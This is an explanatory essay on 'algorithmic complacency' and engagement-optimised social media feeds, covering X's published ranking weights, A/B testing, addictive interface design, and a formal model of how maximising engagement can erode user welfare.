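# Algorithmic complacency: engagement-optimised feeds, the comparison with casinos, and the case for naming and regulating the harm

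## What is algorithmic complacency?

Algorithmic complacency is the habit of letting software decide what one reads, watches and listens to online instead of choosing for oneself. Alec Watson, who runs Technology Connections, a YouTube channel about how everyday machines work, popularised the term in a video essay of 22 February 2025, "Algorithms are breaking how we think". The term is part of a wider dispute about social media and video platforms. Critics argue that companies tune these platforms to hold people's attention, that their methods resemble those of casinos, and that governments should regulate them similarly to casinos. Sceptics reply that people use the platforms because they like them, and that claims of addiction and exploitation go beyond the evidence.

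A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond to them. The stream of items it presents, usually endless, is the feed; YouTube's home page is one example. Engagement means user activity that a company can measure, such as watching, clicking, liking, commenting and returning. Engagement optimisation means training and tuning a feed to increase that activity. The restriction to measurable activity matters because a company automatically records how long people watch, but doesn't learn whether they were glad to have spent the time unless somebody asks them.

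Posts can also find an audience without a recommender system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes three simplified models of how posts spread. In the subscription model, a post goes to the people who signed up to hear from its author, much as in broadcasting. In the network model, it spreads as far as the people who see it choose to pass it on. In the algorithmic model, software learns from past engagement which users have similar interests, and a post is most likely to reach the users whose interests are closest to the poster's. Watson complains that people have drifted from the subscription model to the algorithmic one without much thought.

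### Watson's essay

BriefRead's *Algorithms are breaking how we think*, a written summary of Watson's video, defines algorithmic complacency as a growing tendency to rely on what an algorithm picks, and even to prefer it to what one could pick for oneself. The preference worries Watson, who has in mind people who ignore an alternative one click away, not people who have no alternative to a feed. Watson opens the video with a picture of an old Silvertone radio and challenges viewers to find out what it is from the image alone. Anyone can do this by looking closely and using a search engine, but Watson fears that people are losing the skill. *Algorithmic Age*, a blog essay on the same theme, quotes Watson's warning about "surrendering your agency in ways you may not realize".

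The essay's main evidence comes from Watson's own channel, Technology Connections. YouTube's subscriptions feed lists videos from the channels a user has chosen to follow, rather than videos selected by a recommender system. BriefRead reports that less than 3 per cent of the channel's views come from this feed. Watson interprets the figure as a sign of how widely viewers prefer algorithmic selection to their own.

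That number measures something narrower than complacency. People who have not subscribed to a channel cannot reach it through their subscriptions, so their views lower the share. A list of new uploads also does little for old videos, which can attract viewers through search and recommendation for years. Suppose a channel gets 100 views, 70 from people who do not subscribe and 20 from subscribers looking up old videos. Even if every subscriber used the list to find each new video, the list would account for only 10 of the 100 views.

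Viewers' accounts are mixed. One commenter in an online discussion of the video called the subscriptions page a "graveyard of interests" and relied on the home page, which reliably showed new work from favourite creators. That sounds like a considered choice. Another didn't know the subscriptions page existed until someone in the discussion mentioned it, which fits Watson's diagnosis much better. Figures for subscribers alone, together with some measure of what they would prefer on reflection, would be far stronger evidence than one channel's traffic.

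Watson extends the worry beyond video. In the essay's example, navigation apps favour the fastest route over the most sensible one, which can cost drivers money and cut them off from the places they pass through. Feeds cause what scholars call context collapse, where strangers misread a conversation between friends because they lack the background. Feeds also favour posts that provoke a reaction over posts with nuance, which Watson links to polarisation. Watson acknowledges the benefits of recommendations but asks viewers to use them in moderation, know their limits, and go back to looking for things themselves.

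A blog post published the same day as the essay and under the same title, *Algorithms are breaking how we think* (2025), agreed that fewer people now seek out things to read or watch, and expressed hope that more would choose carefully whom they give that control to. Podcasts also took up the phrase. The Create Unknown's *Are Algorithms Controlling Us?* credits Watson with coining it, and Secrets of Technology's *Are You Thinking or Scrolling?* uses it to give practical advice on digital habits. These responses show that the term appealed to people who already think about technology, but they are not evidence that the habit has become more common.

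### The older idea of automation complacency

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about complacency for decades. They typically study operators, such as pilots, who supervise an automatic system while doing other things. Automation complacency occurs when an operator trusts the system enough to stop checking it properly and so misses a fault.

The standard review of the experimental literature is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Both novices and experts show it, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review links complacency to automation bias, the tendency to make errors by relying on an imperfect decision aid. People may miss a problem because the aid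 gave no alert (an omission error) or act on its bad advice (a commission error). Training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

Some of this carries over naturally to feeds. Someone scrolling on a bus or at the end of a working day has little attention to spare for checking what the feed selects. An error of omission would be never learning of an article because the feed left it out, and an error of commission would be watching a video only because it came next. If the parallel holds, long experience with feeds may offer no protection. The parallel would also cast doubt on Watson's remedy, which is essentially to pay more attention. Laboratory studies suggest that changing the system may do more than urging its users to be careful. But those studies come from people supervising machines at work, and it is a guess that people relaxing at home behave the same way.

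Other parts of the classic account of complacency do not apply to feeds. Unlike an operator, a viewer has no duty to monitor the system. An autopilot that drifts off course is objectively in error, but no instrument shows that a feed has served the wrong video. The pilot and the autopilot's manufacturer also both want the plane to arrive, whereas a viewer and a company that sells advertising may want different things from the time the viewer spends on the feed. The classic account does not cover that possibility.

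Basu and Dave (2024), in *Algorithms and Justice*, base their account of algorithmic complacency on automation complacency. They start from a description of automation complacency as a state with "a low index of suspicion" and define algorithmic complacency as trusting algorithmic systems too much and examining them too little. They think users not only follow bad suggestions but also gradually hand over part of the work of forming and revising their beliefs. The paper is a philosophical analysis and doesn't measure how common this is. Its publication date doesn't establish who used the phrase first, because the issue is dated March 2024 but the text cites works from 2025.

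A low index of suspicion is a poor description of some heavy users. Emily Weinstein, who studies young people and technology at Harvard, reports in Mineo's *Lately, my algorithm is trash* (2026) that teenagers now talk about "my algorithm" constantly, often to complain about it. They know some of the ways they shape their feeds and say that others baffle them. One 16-year-old described a feed full of posts that made marrying at 18 and having children by 20 seem expected, but recognised that this was "not everybody's reality". On this account, these teenagers pay attention to the algorithm but don't fully understand how to steer it.

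### "The algorithm suggested it to me"

An early objection to Watson came from a viewer of the channel, in an online discussion of a blog post inspired by the essay. The viewer had discovered Technology Connections nine years earlier, when YouTube suggested it after they watched another channel's film of a vinyl record's grooves under an electron microscope. They could not have searched for a channel they had never heard of. The viewer borrowed a distinction from decision theory between exploring, or trying unfamiliar options, and exploiting, or returning to options already known to be good. Recommendations help people explore, while subscriptions help them return to what they like, and many people subscribe to channels they first found through recommendations. Presumably many of the other 97 per cent of Watson's views also came from recommendations, in which case the warning about relying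 on them would have reached many viewers that way.

Defenders of the essay reasonably replied that someone can value the suggestions beside a video they deliberately opened and still object to a feed that serves as the main way into a platform. With suggestions, the person still has to pick the next video, whereas a feed requires much less of them. Another commenter doubted that the vinyl enthusiast was typical, since people who seek out educational videos are unusually keen to learn, and a system that suits them may affect everyone else quite differently.

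José Marichal, a political scientist at California Lutheran University who wrote *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, uses the same distinction and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that the algorithmic economy discourages people from exploring widely because those who do are unpredictable consumers, and that users may be comfortable enough with the familiar to see no reason to explore. Both accounts could be true of different people, or of the same person in different years. The vinyl story shows that recommendations can widen someone's interests, but not how often they do.

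### Users who stop choosing, and platforms that exploit them

Discussions of the essay tend to conflate two claims, though either can be true without the other. The first is that users have stopped choosing for themselves, and the second is that platforms exploit users' weaknesses to hold their attention.

People can let somebody else choose for them without being exploited. WHYY's *Peak algorithm*, a public-radio report on human and machine curation, includes Miguel Gomez, who ran a video shop near Philadelphia until 2021. Gomez once steered a customer who usually rented art-house films towards *Rubin & Ed*, a comedy about a man crossing a desert to bury his cat, and she loved it. In the reverse case, a person who understands how feeds work and resents them might decide to stop at midnight and still be scrolling at two. This person is not complacent, yet the charge against the platform may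 be strongest here.

YouTube's history suggests that visitors left the choice of videos to others before the current complaints about algorithms. WHYY also interviewed Mia Quagliarello, who from 2006 led a team of "coolhunters" that picked videos for the site's home page. After Google bought the company in November 2006, Quagliarello recalls, executives began pressing for videos that would keep people on the site longer, and in 2010 the company disbanded the team. She was on the losing side of the argument, but her account is right that the criteria for choosing videos changed much more than the extent to which visitors chose for themselves.

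The claim about platforms also predates Watson. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in Scientific American that YouTube's trouble with noxious recommendations was structural, because its business model rewards whatever people watch most. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, has this kind of worry but does not object to delegation. He told Mineo that he likes recommendation algorithms, is grateful when one finds him a new book on constitutional law, and is happy never to see anything about hockey or Jell-O. He objects when a system exploits people's lack of information or their behavioural biases, such as a focus on the short term.

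The two claims require different evidence and differ on who is responsible. Surveys and experiments on how people choose bear on the first, and better habits might be enough to solve the problem it describes. The second depends on what companies optimise for and how that affects people. If it holds, asking users to try harder does not address the cause.

### The argument in five steps

Watson's essay is mostly about users, but the case for regulating feeds somewhat like casinos rests on the claim about platforms.

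1. Feeds maximise engagement. Companies that live on advertising train their recommender systems to keep people watching, clicking and returning. The claim weakens to the extent that they also rank by other things, such as users' answers to surveys.
2. Engagement departs from what users want. People spend more time on feeds, or spend it on different things, than they would choose on reflection. If engagement were a reliable sign of what people value, maximising it would just be good service.
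3. The gap comes from exploitable tendencies, as in machine gambling. Critics hold that feeds, like slot machines, keep people going with unpredictable rewards. A duller explanation is that companies optimise clicks because clicks are easy to count, and the mismatch is an accident of measurement.
4. The resulting harm is serious and wrongful. Each adjective needs its own defence. A company might wrong someone over a trivial loss of time, and a person might lose a great deal of sleep to a good novel without anyone having done wrong.
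5. Naming and regulating the harm would help. This is a prediction about people and institutions. Someone could accept everything before it and still expect a name to change nothing, or expect companies to work around the rules.

For adults, at least, the case for regulation depends much more on whether engagement differs from what users want than on the comparison with gambling. If that comparison fails, engagement optimisation might still do serious harm through careless measurement, and the remedy would then look more like a product-safety standard than a gaming licence. But if engagement matches what adults want, a regulator would be protecting them from their own considered preferences.

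In an ordinary market, customers who notice that a product serves them badly go elsewhere, so the seller has to improve it or lose them. Complacent users, who no longer check what a feed is doing for them or have forgotten that they could choose for themselves, don't put that pressure on the company. The feed can then drift far from what they want before the company loses anything by it.

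## How does a feed decide what to show next?

The claim that feeds maximise engagement is partly about engineering, and X, formerly Twitter, has published enough code for outsiders to check some of it. The company released code in 2023, revised it in 2025 and opened a second, rebuilt repository in 2026. Documentation that X (2026) released in May describes how it assembles "For You", the feed people see by default when they open the app, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

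Other platforms differ in detail, but the Knight First Amendment Institute holds that almost every social media recommender, at its core, ranks items by how likely the user is to engage with them. A company may care about advertising revenue, contented users or even civic goals, but these don't determine which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. Platforms use engagement as a stand-in for these goals because they can see immediately whether a user reacts to each post.

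### Gathering candidates

When someone opens For You on X, the system loads their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then collects recent posts from those accounts and uses a pair of neural networks to search everyone else's posts. The first network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and the second turns each post into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results measures how similar they are, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates. This takes so little computing that the system can sift millions of posts before a slower model examines a few of them closely.

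Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of X's code backwards from the finished feed. They found that it gathers about 1,700 candidates for each request, and about 35 separate sources supply the posts from accounts the user does not follow. Filters then discard duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and anything from people the user has blocked.

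### Predicting actions and adding them up

A larger model then estimates the probability of each action this user might take on each remaining post. X's documentation lists fifteen such actions. Most signal interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, lingering on the post or following its author, but four signal dislike: pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The model considers each post separately, so a post's score does not depend on the other posts.

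The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. For a user *u* and a post *i*, with *n* possible actions:

score(u, i) = w₁ × P₁(u, i) + w₂ × P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(u, i)

Here P₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, w₁ is the weight the company gives that action, and so on. The company gives positive weights to actions it wants more of and negative weights to signs of dislike.

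What a feed shows next depends heavily on the weights it gives to users' actions. In an invented example, a feed counts only three actions, with a weight of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for "not interested".

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score, reply weight 10 | Score, reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political provocation | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
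| Bicycle repair video | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

With the original weights, the provocation ranks first, with a score of 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.08 − 20 × 0.015 = 0.60. If the company cuts the reply weight from 10 to 2, the order reverses and the holiday photo ranks first. The order changes because the company now values replies less, even though the user's predicted reactions are the same.

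Platforms have used different measures of engagement to rank posts. According to the Knight essay, Facebook used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments that it called "Meaningful Social Interactions". YouTube ranked by expected watch time, so a video the user ignores counts for zero and one they abandon after a minute counts for one minute. TikTok treated watching a video to the end as a strong signal. The essay suggests that this may be why videos under 15 seconds, which are easy to finish, still dominated TikTok after it allowed longer ones.

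### The weights X published

Bekavac and Mayer recount that the files the company released in 2023 included weights, and that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In the 2025 code, all 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero, and the release left out the real values. On 13 August 2026, the company published the weights it was then using. The fullest list is in Antipov (2026), a Russian-language news report titled *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

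| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have done, as X explained in a note added the day after the release. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on advice to marketers that wrongly described the weights as points "per action", and other readers mistakenly calculated that one report would cancel 468 likes. X also explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Taking a thousand as the ratio, reports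 subtract 234 ÷ 1,000, or 0.234, for every 0.5 that likes add, so reports typically lower a post's score by less than half as much as likes raise it.

The negative weights complicate the charge that feeds simply maximise activity. Blocking an author is a measurable activity, but X counts it heavily against similar posts. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*, welcomed the same feature in the 2023 code because it lets users improve their feeds by showing what they don't want. Still, the table includes only reactions at the moment of viewing, not users' later judgement of the time they spent.

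X also keeps changing the weights. Peter Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and, by early December, −55.72. If his reading is right, the first two increases were exactly 10 per cent each and the latest was 5 per cent, which looks like someone adjusting the weight and watching what happens. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, since doubling all of them would change nothing. The penalty for "not interested" has therefore fallen from 86 likes to 79, even though the raw number has grown.

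X may soon give more weight to viewing time. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said the company was building models that better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Mick found that the December formula already included a score for finishing a video, but with a weight of zero.

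X's documentation says the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that a model, rather than a programmer, predicts which posts suit which users. People still choose how to weight those predictions, and so decide what the predictions are used for.

### Re-ranking, logging and retraining

X adjusts the list sorted by score before it becomes the feed. In the August code, it multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that one account doesn't fill the screen, and another program moves similar posts apart. Another rule lifts some new posts by authors with few followers towards the fifteenth or sixteenth position, where they can get their first few reactions. Safety filters keep spam, malicious links and some sexual or violent material away from strangers. Finally,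 the system inserts advertisements and other modules.

Payment can also affect ranking. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code quadrupled the scores of posts by authors with a paid blue checkmark when the viewer followed them, and doubled the scores for other viewers. The 2025 version no longer applied these explicit boosts. The checkmark was now an input to the ranking model. It might raise or lower a post's score, but the code does not show by how much.

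So X does rank by things other than engagement, but most of these rules adjust an existing engagement score, much as a supermarket might sort its shelves by profit and then spread the crisps across several aisles.

The system records how users respond to the feed and uses those records to shape later feeds. A like is soon added to the user's history, which is part of the input for their next request. More slowly, engineers use the records of many users to retrain the model, adjusting it to reduce the difference between the probabilities it predicted and what people did. After that, one person's behaviour changes the predictions for others who resemble them.

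The system learns only from what it has shown. If it never shows a user opera, it can't learn that the user would have loved it, so its prediction stays low. The boost for small authors partly corrects this by deliberately showing people some posts whose appeal is uncertain.

Bekavac and Mayer counted thirteen places where the running code of X's 2025 release depended on something the company had withheld, including the ranking model and the weights. The August 2026 release supplied weights for the newer system, but their audit points to a general problem: outsiders cannot confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, the researcher Thickstun says the decisions are also moving into neural networks that the company's own engineers don't understand. Publishing the equation does little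 to explain why the model predicts that a particular person will reply to a particular post.

### How experiments pick the winner

Companies experiment to find the right weight for a reply, because nobody can work it out by reasoning alone. In an A/B test, a company randomly divides users into two groups, shows one the current product and the other a changed version, and compares what they do. X's code supports such tests because, as Bekavac and Mayer note, its parameters can take different values in different experiment groups.

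The method can detect very small differences when the groups are large. Suppose a million people with the old feed spend an average of 40 minutes a day on it, and a million with the new one spend 40.2. If the standard deviation between individuals is 45 minutes, chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 0.06 minutes between groups of this size. The extra twelve seconds are therefore probably a real effect, and the company adopts the change. No user would notice the difference, but forty such increases of half a per cent would add 22 per cent to the time people spend if they compounded fully.

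Such a test shows whether a change raises the number, but not why. The new feed might gain the same twelve seconds by finding better videos or by showing something hard to resist just when tired people would otherwise have gone to bed. A company can select features this way without understanding why they work, much as animal breeders changed the shape of dogs without knowing any genetics. If it runs thousands of tests and keeps whatever raises time spent or return visits, it will accumulate features that work, including some that exploit a human weakness no engineer had in mind.

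Before 2012, according to the Knight essay, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, spread across the site. Presumably nobody at YouTube had asked for these, but the ranking rewarded clicks and uploaders learned what got them. Watch time, the measure that replaced clicks, penalises videos that people open and immediately leave, though it has flaws of its own. More recently, X has tended to amplify posts that conflict with users' own values. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to people's readiness to engage with what they disagree with.

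Companies can guard against this by also tracking complaints, survey answers and whether people still use the app six months later, which would catch some changes that annoy users into leaving. Long-run return visits are a better measure than minutes spent in one evening, but they can't distinguish someone who comes back gladly from someone who has deleted and reinstalled the app three times. To tell them apart, companies would have to ask users or watch what they do when they have a real chance to limit their use.

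### What the interface adds

The ranking system selects the next item, and the interface determines how much effort it takes to reach it or to stop. Critics trace several interface features to gambling machines. *A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of teenagers' safety settings, cites a review of 43 papers that identified eleven designs that capture attention in damaging ways.

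Infinite scroll loads more items before the user reaches the bottom, so the feed never ends. Reaching the last page of a newspaper gives the reader an occasion to do something else, and an endless feed removes that occasion. Infinite scroll also makes the ranking more valuable to the company, because there is always room for another well-chosen item. Dong and colleagues describe a study of Twitter in which users felt more in control when the app showed them that they had reached the end of the new posts.

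Autoplay starts the next video unless the user intervenes, which changes what watch time means as well as how much people watch. When a person has to press a button, viewing begins with a small decision. With autoplay, the person may just not have got round to stopping the video, but a system that ranks by watch time still credits it. Dong and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which turning autoplay off reduced both daily viewing and session length. Afterwards, some participants wanted autoplay back for its convenience while others valued the extra moment to think, so it is hard to call the feature purely an imposition or purely a service.

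Pull-to-refresh lets the user request a new selection of posts by dragging the screen down. X's system assembles the For You feed afresh at every request and filters out posts that the user has seen or that it has recently served, so a second pull almost always brings something new. Because of the ranking, the user can't be sure the new posts will be any good, but can easily pull again.

Unlike the other three features, which lengthen a visit, notifications start one when the app is closed. Software also chooses which events to interrupt people for, so the recommender system reaches people who are not using the app. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's released push-notification service still calls a recommendation service from 2023 that by default puts posts from paying accounts first.

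A feed could use the same ranking but show twenty items per page, with a "more" button, no autoplay and no alerts. It would still favour the items with the highest predicted engagement, but users would have to decide every few minutes whether to continue. Regulators could therefore change how long people spend on a feed by setting rules for its interface, even if the ranking weights stayed the same. If they regulated only the weights, the endless page could remain.

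### From friends to strangers

The first social media feeds had little to choose from. Early Facebook and Twitter used the subscription model, in which users see posts from the accounts they follow, and according to the Knight essay they had no button for resharing a post. Adding one moved them to the network model, in which posts also spread through reshares. The platforms then began ranking posts, at first to order the ones users had already signed up for. The order mattered a good deal, since Instagram reported that in 2016 people saw only 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds. TikTok then showed that a feed could do without the social network almost entirely, and its rivals followed.

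In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg found that users spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, viewing content from friends. Most of the time on both apps went to video, increasingly short videos that software recommends from accounts the viewer does not follow. The findings come from an antitrust case, Federal Trade Commission v. Meta, in which the commission argued that Meta, which owns both apps, had monopolised the business of connecting friends and family. Boasberg ruled for Meta.

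The figures suited Meta, which argued in its defence that it competes with TikTok and YouTube for the same idle minutes. They are also shares of time, so the share spent on friends' posts can fall even if people look at those posts for as long as before. Someone who spends ten minutes a day on friends' posts and then adds 49 minutes of recommended video matches the Facebook figure. The remaining time doesn't all go to strangers' videos, because people also follow celebrities, shops and local groups. Even so, a person who opens Instagram to see friends now spends most of the visit on other things.

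The change gives the company far more control. A feed of friends' posts runs out and is dull on a quiet day, whereas a feed that can draw on everything anyone has uploaded always has something that scores well. The balance between followed and recommended accounts can also shift by accident. In July 2026, X fixed a fault in its recommendation system that may have been filling feeds with accounts users did not follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026).

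Creators also lose some control, because a large following guarantees less when the system finds a separate audience for every post. A 2022 study cited in the Knight essay found that a TikTok account's most-viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as its median video, compared with 40 times on YouTube. Creators who can't predict which video will succeed have good reason to keep making more and to copy whatever worked last time.

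### Feeds that make their own videos

The ranking described so far can only pick the best of the videos that people have already thought of and filmed. A system that generates video could instead search all the videos it can produce, including ones no person would have bothered to make, for the one with the highest predicted score for a single viewer.

*Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated to Prevent the Rise of "Digital Heroin"*, a position paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, argues that generating content for each viewer in real time would make compulsive use much worse. Today a creator posts a video, waits to see how it performs and tries something different next week. The paper predicts that real-time generation will shorten that loop to seconds, so that the content adapts while the person is watching it. It warns that combining this with engagement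 optimisation could produce something like an addictive drug, and calls for government controls like those on addictive substances, particularly for minors.

The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is a forecast based on research about existing social media. There is also a technical reason to doubt it. A model that predicts engagement learns from videos people have already seen, and its predictions become less reliable for videos unlike those. A generator optimised for a high predicted score may therefore produce videos that the model overrates before it produces any that viewers find gripping. Rapid feedback from viewers would correct some of these errors, so the problem might delay the outcome forecast in the paper without preventing it.

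In October, *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) described OpenAI's Sora 2, whose hyper-realistic clips were widespread on social media in late 2025, as "now-defunct". It also mentions Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-generated video, which critics blame for lowering the quality of what people see. In these products, a person usually typed the request for each video, and other people then saw the result in a ranked feed. Both are some way from a feed that generates a video for one viewer while they watch.

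Generated video has spread much further through the ordinary feeds. Google has built its Veo 3 generator into YouTube Shorts, and TikTok pays creators partly according to how many views they attract. Li and Banks describe a one-minute AI-generated melodrama, with 186.5 million views, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one. A Facebook vice-president has said that the company ranks such material like anything else, so a user who likes or shares one of these videos can expect more of them. Platforms offer a "not interested" button as the remedy, but research that Li and Banks cite suggests it may often seem ineffective. This is perhaps because one press adds only a single piece of evidence to the formula's prediction about that user, while the cat video already has evidence from 186 million views in its favour.

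## Can maximising engagement leave users worse off?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. It gives platforms their best defence. Someone who watches videos for an hour gives up an hour of something else, so their viewing is arguably better evidence of what they want than a survey answer, which requires no sacrifice and lets people flatter themselves. If a feed disappoints them, they can close it and open a rival's. On this view, a company that maximises engagement is learning what people like and giving them more of it.

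*Aligning recommender systems as cause area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) argues that clicks, time spent and daily active users are "only weakly correlated with what users care about". Sceptics reply that someone has to measure this correlation, and that a plausible story about a technology with billions of users is a poor guide to its effects.

Revealed preference also had a problem before feeds existed, because people's choices can contradict each other. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, cite a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, whose customers added films to their queues in one order and watched them in another. One of the three had a similar experience with Netflix when it still posted discs. The first film they ordered was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours. They returned it unwatched four months later and finally saw it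 on a 15-hour flight. Ordering the film and leaving it unwatched were both choices, and revealed preference alone doesn't show which one reflected what the customer wanted.

### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this kind of conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so greed can't explain anything that goes wrong. The platform is like a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest who emptied it was hoping someone would take it away.

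The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the paper treats its preferences as the user's real ones, a philosophical choice related to the idea of second-order desires. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value that system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
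- *W* is the value of the outside option, meaning whatever the user would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 wants another.
- *p*, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A session has two phases. In the first, the user's system 2 still wants to continue. The user consumes one item, wants a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, so on average the user consumes 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*) items in this phase. Each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*.

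After that, system 2 has had enough, but it can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The probability of being carried into at least one unwanted item is *p*, into at least two *p*², and so on, for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items. The user gets nothing from these and loses *W* on each. Adding the phases together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

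System 2 also decides whether to open the app, based on what tends to happen next. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away, and engagement and utility are both zero.

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, so system 2 wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The company then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items per session | Expected utility |
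|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement rises by half while the user's benefit disappears. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. The company would see sessions lengthen steadily until the user abruptly quit. This may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the platform's heaviest users.

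A utility of zero means the user is no better off than if the app did not exist. In this model they can't end up worse off than that, because system 2 correctly forecasts the outcome and would stay away. So engagement optimisation can take away everything a person gains from a feed, but it does net harm only if users misjudge what will happen when they open the app. If someone expects a moreishness of 0.8 but the actual value is 0.9, they open the app expecting to gain 1 but instead lose 4.

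The paper distinguishes moreishness from addiction. In formal models of addictive substances, past use changes how much a person wants the substance and how they feel without it. In the paper's model, each session starts afresh and the content doesn't adapt to the user. The model therefore shows that users can end up worse off even without forming a habit, but it can't show how much a habit would add to the harm.

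### Two feeds with identical statistics

A company that sees longer sessions would like to know whether span or moreishness has increased, but the two have almost the same effect in the formula for session length. For example, suppose two feeds have items worth 3 each, with *W* still at 1.

| Feed | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
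| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Both feeds produce sessions of 14 items on average. More data on session lengths wouldn't distinguish them, because swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the share of sessions that end after any given number of items. An A/B test of session length would show no difference between the feeds, even though one is worth sixteen times as much to its users as the other.

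Engagement and utility can diverge even without moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, the more engaging content must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can arise without any weakness of will. Suppose a viewer values the time each video takes at 1. One video worth 10 that shows how to fix a dripping tap gives a net gain of 9. A ten-part series that teaches the same thing, with each part worth 1.2, gives a net gain of only 2. The viewer sensibly watches all ten parts, and the company records ten times the engagement.

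Moreishness is not always bad, since things that grab people are often also more enjoyable. In the first example, suppose each item's value rises by 0.4 times its moreishness. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the average session from 10 items to 11 and increases utility from 5 to 6. Beyond that point utility falls, and it reaches zero when sessions average nearly 19 items. Maximising engagement would serve users well at first and badly later, and the session data would not show when this changed.

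In the model, the platforms' defence succeeds if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Maximising engagement then gives users nearly as much value as they could get. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. These conditions may hold for lectures but not for celebrity gossip on the same site.

A company needs other evidence to find out which kind of content it has. It could ask people after a session how they feel about the time they spent. In feed A, longer sessions would tend to get better ratings, because people wanted most of the extra items. In feed B, ratings would eventually fall as sessions got longer. The company could also suggest breaks. A break has little effect on someone who still wants to watch, but it gives system 2 a chance to end the session if only system 1 is keeping the user there. A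 feed that loses many people at each break is therefore probably moreish. Comparing how autoplay affects different kinds of video would give similar information.

A menu of suggestions, which some of Watson's defenders preferred to a feed, has mixed effects in the model. Having to choose the next video interrupts system 1, but every thumbnail is another chance to catch its attention. If each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one in a menu of ten will. A company that picks the number of suggestions to maximise engagement will usually show more than is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues constructed a case where it shows fewer.

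### Looking for a better measure

Even users with perfect self-control can lose out when a company maximises clicks rather than value to users. Suppose a site shows two videos at a time. Everyone gets a value of 2 from popular videos, while one user in ten would get 10 from a video on a niche subject that doesn't interest the rest. Showing two popular videos is the safest way to get a click, because someone who dislikes one may pick the other, but it gives users an average value of 2. Showing one of each would raise the average by 40 per cent, to 2.8 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10).

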